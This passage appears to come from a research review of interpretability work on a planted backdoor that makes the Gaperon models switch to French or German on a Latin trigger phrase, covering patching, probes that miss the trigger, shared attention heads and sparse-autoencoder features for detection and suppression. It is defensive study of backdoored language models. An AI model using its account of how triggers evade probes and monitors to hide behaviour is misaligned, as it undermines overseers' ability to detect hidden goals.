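Random noise can also disrupt more than the trigger. It garbled the output in six of ten test cases, so the team repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31 differed by only about 3 percentage points between the two methods. At layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with words, so it is less certain how early the last token begins to matter.

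### Why language probes missed the signal

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. They classified the triggered text as English from layer 17 to layer 26, and classified it confidently as French only at the end of the network. Yet the patching experiments show that the last token carried the signal for French throughout.

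As a toy example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, p and q. Ordinary French sets p to 1, the trigger sets q to 1, and the last layer produces French if p + q is above 0.5. A probe trained on ordinary French and English learns to use p alone, so it misses the trigger, even though the last layer produces French in both cases.

A search for a familiar concept can therefore fail even when the concept is the right one. Someone who suspected a switch to French and looked for French in the middle layers would have found nothing. Such searches sometimes work, as Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents showed.

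The probe result has some weaknesses. The sentence pairs give a consistent direction separating French from English only in layers 0 to 5, which weakens the team's suggestion that the signal is orthogonal to that direction, as q is to p. In layers 16 to 29 the direction is poorly defined, and the team relies on the patching experiments as its main evidence. Sixty sentences are very few for activations with 4,096 numbers, so many different probes would fit them equally well, and some might have detected the trigger. The text before the trigger is also in English, so the probes may have correctly classified the language so far, while the signal concerned the language to come.

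### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

The backdoor partly overlaps with the model's normal handling of language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) listed the ten attention heads that matter most for each trigger and the ten that matter most when the preceding text is naturally in French or German. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists in all three model sizes, whereas random lists would share almost none. The model also relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the backdoor.

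Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring such heads for hijacked signals. A monitor would have to distinguish the trigger from legitimate French, which uses the same heads. Disabling the shared heads made predictions of German text much worse, with or without the trigger. It had little effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they learned so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

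The two studies don't fully agree on which layers are involved. Several of the shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that added to the French signal. The studies used different measures and different replacements for the trigger, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the output

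Corrupting the last token is a crude intervention, so the same group looked for smaller parts of the signal with sparse autoencoders. *LLM Forensics*, from September 2026, covers the two smaller models. The researchers trained autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, then tested the features in three ways:

- For detection, they checked whether a feature is active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary text or in requests to translate into the target language. The translation requests help to rule out features that simply represent French or translation.
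- For suppression, they set up to ten of the best detecting features to zero and measured how much less often the trigger worked.
- For induction, they added a feature's direction d to the activations x of English prompts without the trigger, x′ = x + α · m · d, and counted how often the text switched language. Here m is roughly the feature's highest normal activation and α is a chosen strength.

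The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Where the features are | Detection (F1) | Induction: prompts that switched | Suppression: fall in trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
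| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Attention, MLP and residual-stream features all detected the triggers perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control. Other components may carry the same information forward, so that removing an attention or MLP feature changes nothing. Any of these features could be used to flag the trigger, but disabling the backdoor requires one that affects the output.

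Being able to suppress a behaviour also does not mean being able to induce it. Removing features could stop the German trigger completely, but adding them to ordinary prompts never produced German. The researchers suggest this is because the model learned too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training data. But when they trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one feature produced German from 93% of English prompts. A single feature can therefore be enough to induce German, and the features that detect the trigger may not include it.

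The autoencoders trained without triggers also lost much of the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the activations at layer 15 with reconstructions from the autoencoders that best induced French and German, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. This fits the earlier calculation that training does little to make an autoencoder represent something rare or absent in its data. The loss was smaller at layer 26, where removing features from one such autoencoder cut the German trigger's success from 92% to 39%. The researchers still used the known trigger to choose those features, as Kumar did.

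### Sharing between the two triggers

In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers with strong detectors had at least one detector that responded to both triggers. In the smallest model, none of the ten layers with strong detectors did. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads. The French and German triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Larger models may reuse more of the same components for similar triggers. However, the autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter model had twice as many features as those for the smallest model, and training autoencoders on the largest model was unreliable.

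Feature 11807 in a layer 15 autoencoder was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. These nearly perfect scores can mislead because neither test included the other trigger among its comparison texts. A researcher who knew only about the French trigger would probably have labelled the feature as specific to it. Since the feature is active for both triggers, its activity alone cannot determine which language follows.

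### Evidence from other models and effects

All three studies of the backdoor come from the group that built Gaperon, and the detailed circuit covers one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues could not get clear results for German. The group also tried Apertus, another model family with a planted language trigger, but the trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because the training data contained so few examples of it.

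Switching to French uses an ability the model exercises all the time. A harmful backdoor might instead depend on behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would use existing circuits in the same way. Other backdoors are therefore unlikely to involve the same layers.

Evidence from other models also supports the distinction between features that detect an input and features that control the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They measured how well the words a feature promotes match the words that activate it, and how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the promoted words. Few features scored high on both. Early layers mostly contained features tied to the input, and late layers contained more that affected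 the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful.

### What top examples and visualisations would show

If a dataset contains the trigger, the texts that most activate a trigger detector would show Latin words in English sentences, but nothing about the feature itself would point to French. If the dataset lacks the trigger, these texts would not reveal it, as with any other backdoor. A text optimised to activate the feature could in principle recover the Latin words, but it would not reveal their effect either.

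A feature's top examples also wouldn't show whether it controls the output. The best features in the attention, MLP and residual-stream autoencoders all separate triggered prompts from the comparison texts almost perfectly, so their top examples would look much the same.

In the last layer, the examples for the best French-trigger feature would probably mislead in a different way, by suggesting an ordinary French feature. It was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19% of its activations in the test, and the words it promotes are mostly common French ones. Adding it to English prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing it along with two similar features did not weaken the trigger. It seems to reflect that the model is already set to produce French.

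A feature's effect on the output can reveal some of what its activating examples omit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the text and the promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

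Testing a feature at only one steering strength may miss some of its effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma feature that seemed, from its top examples, to represent statements like "as an AI". At one steering strength, the model instead began to speak as a collective "we".

A feature's effect on the output can also provide clues about what activates it when there are no known examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma 2 features that no text in a large dataset had activated, and built prompts from the words each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. But the method relies on a link between what a feature responds to and what it promotes, and French words would not lead a searcher to the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".
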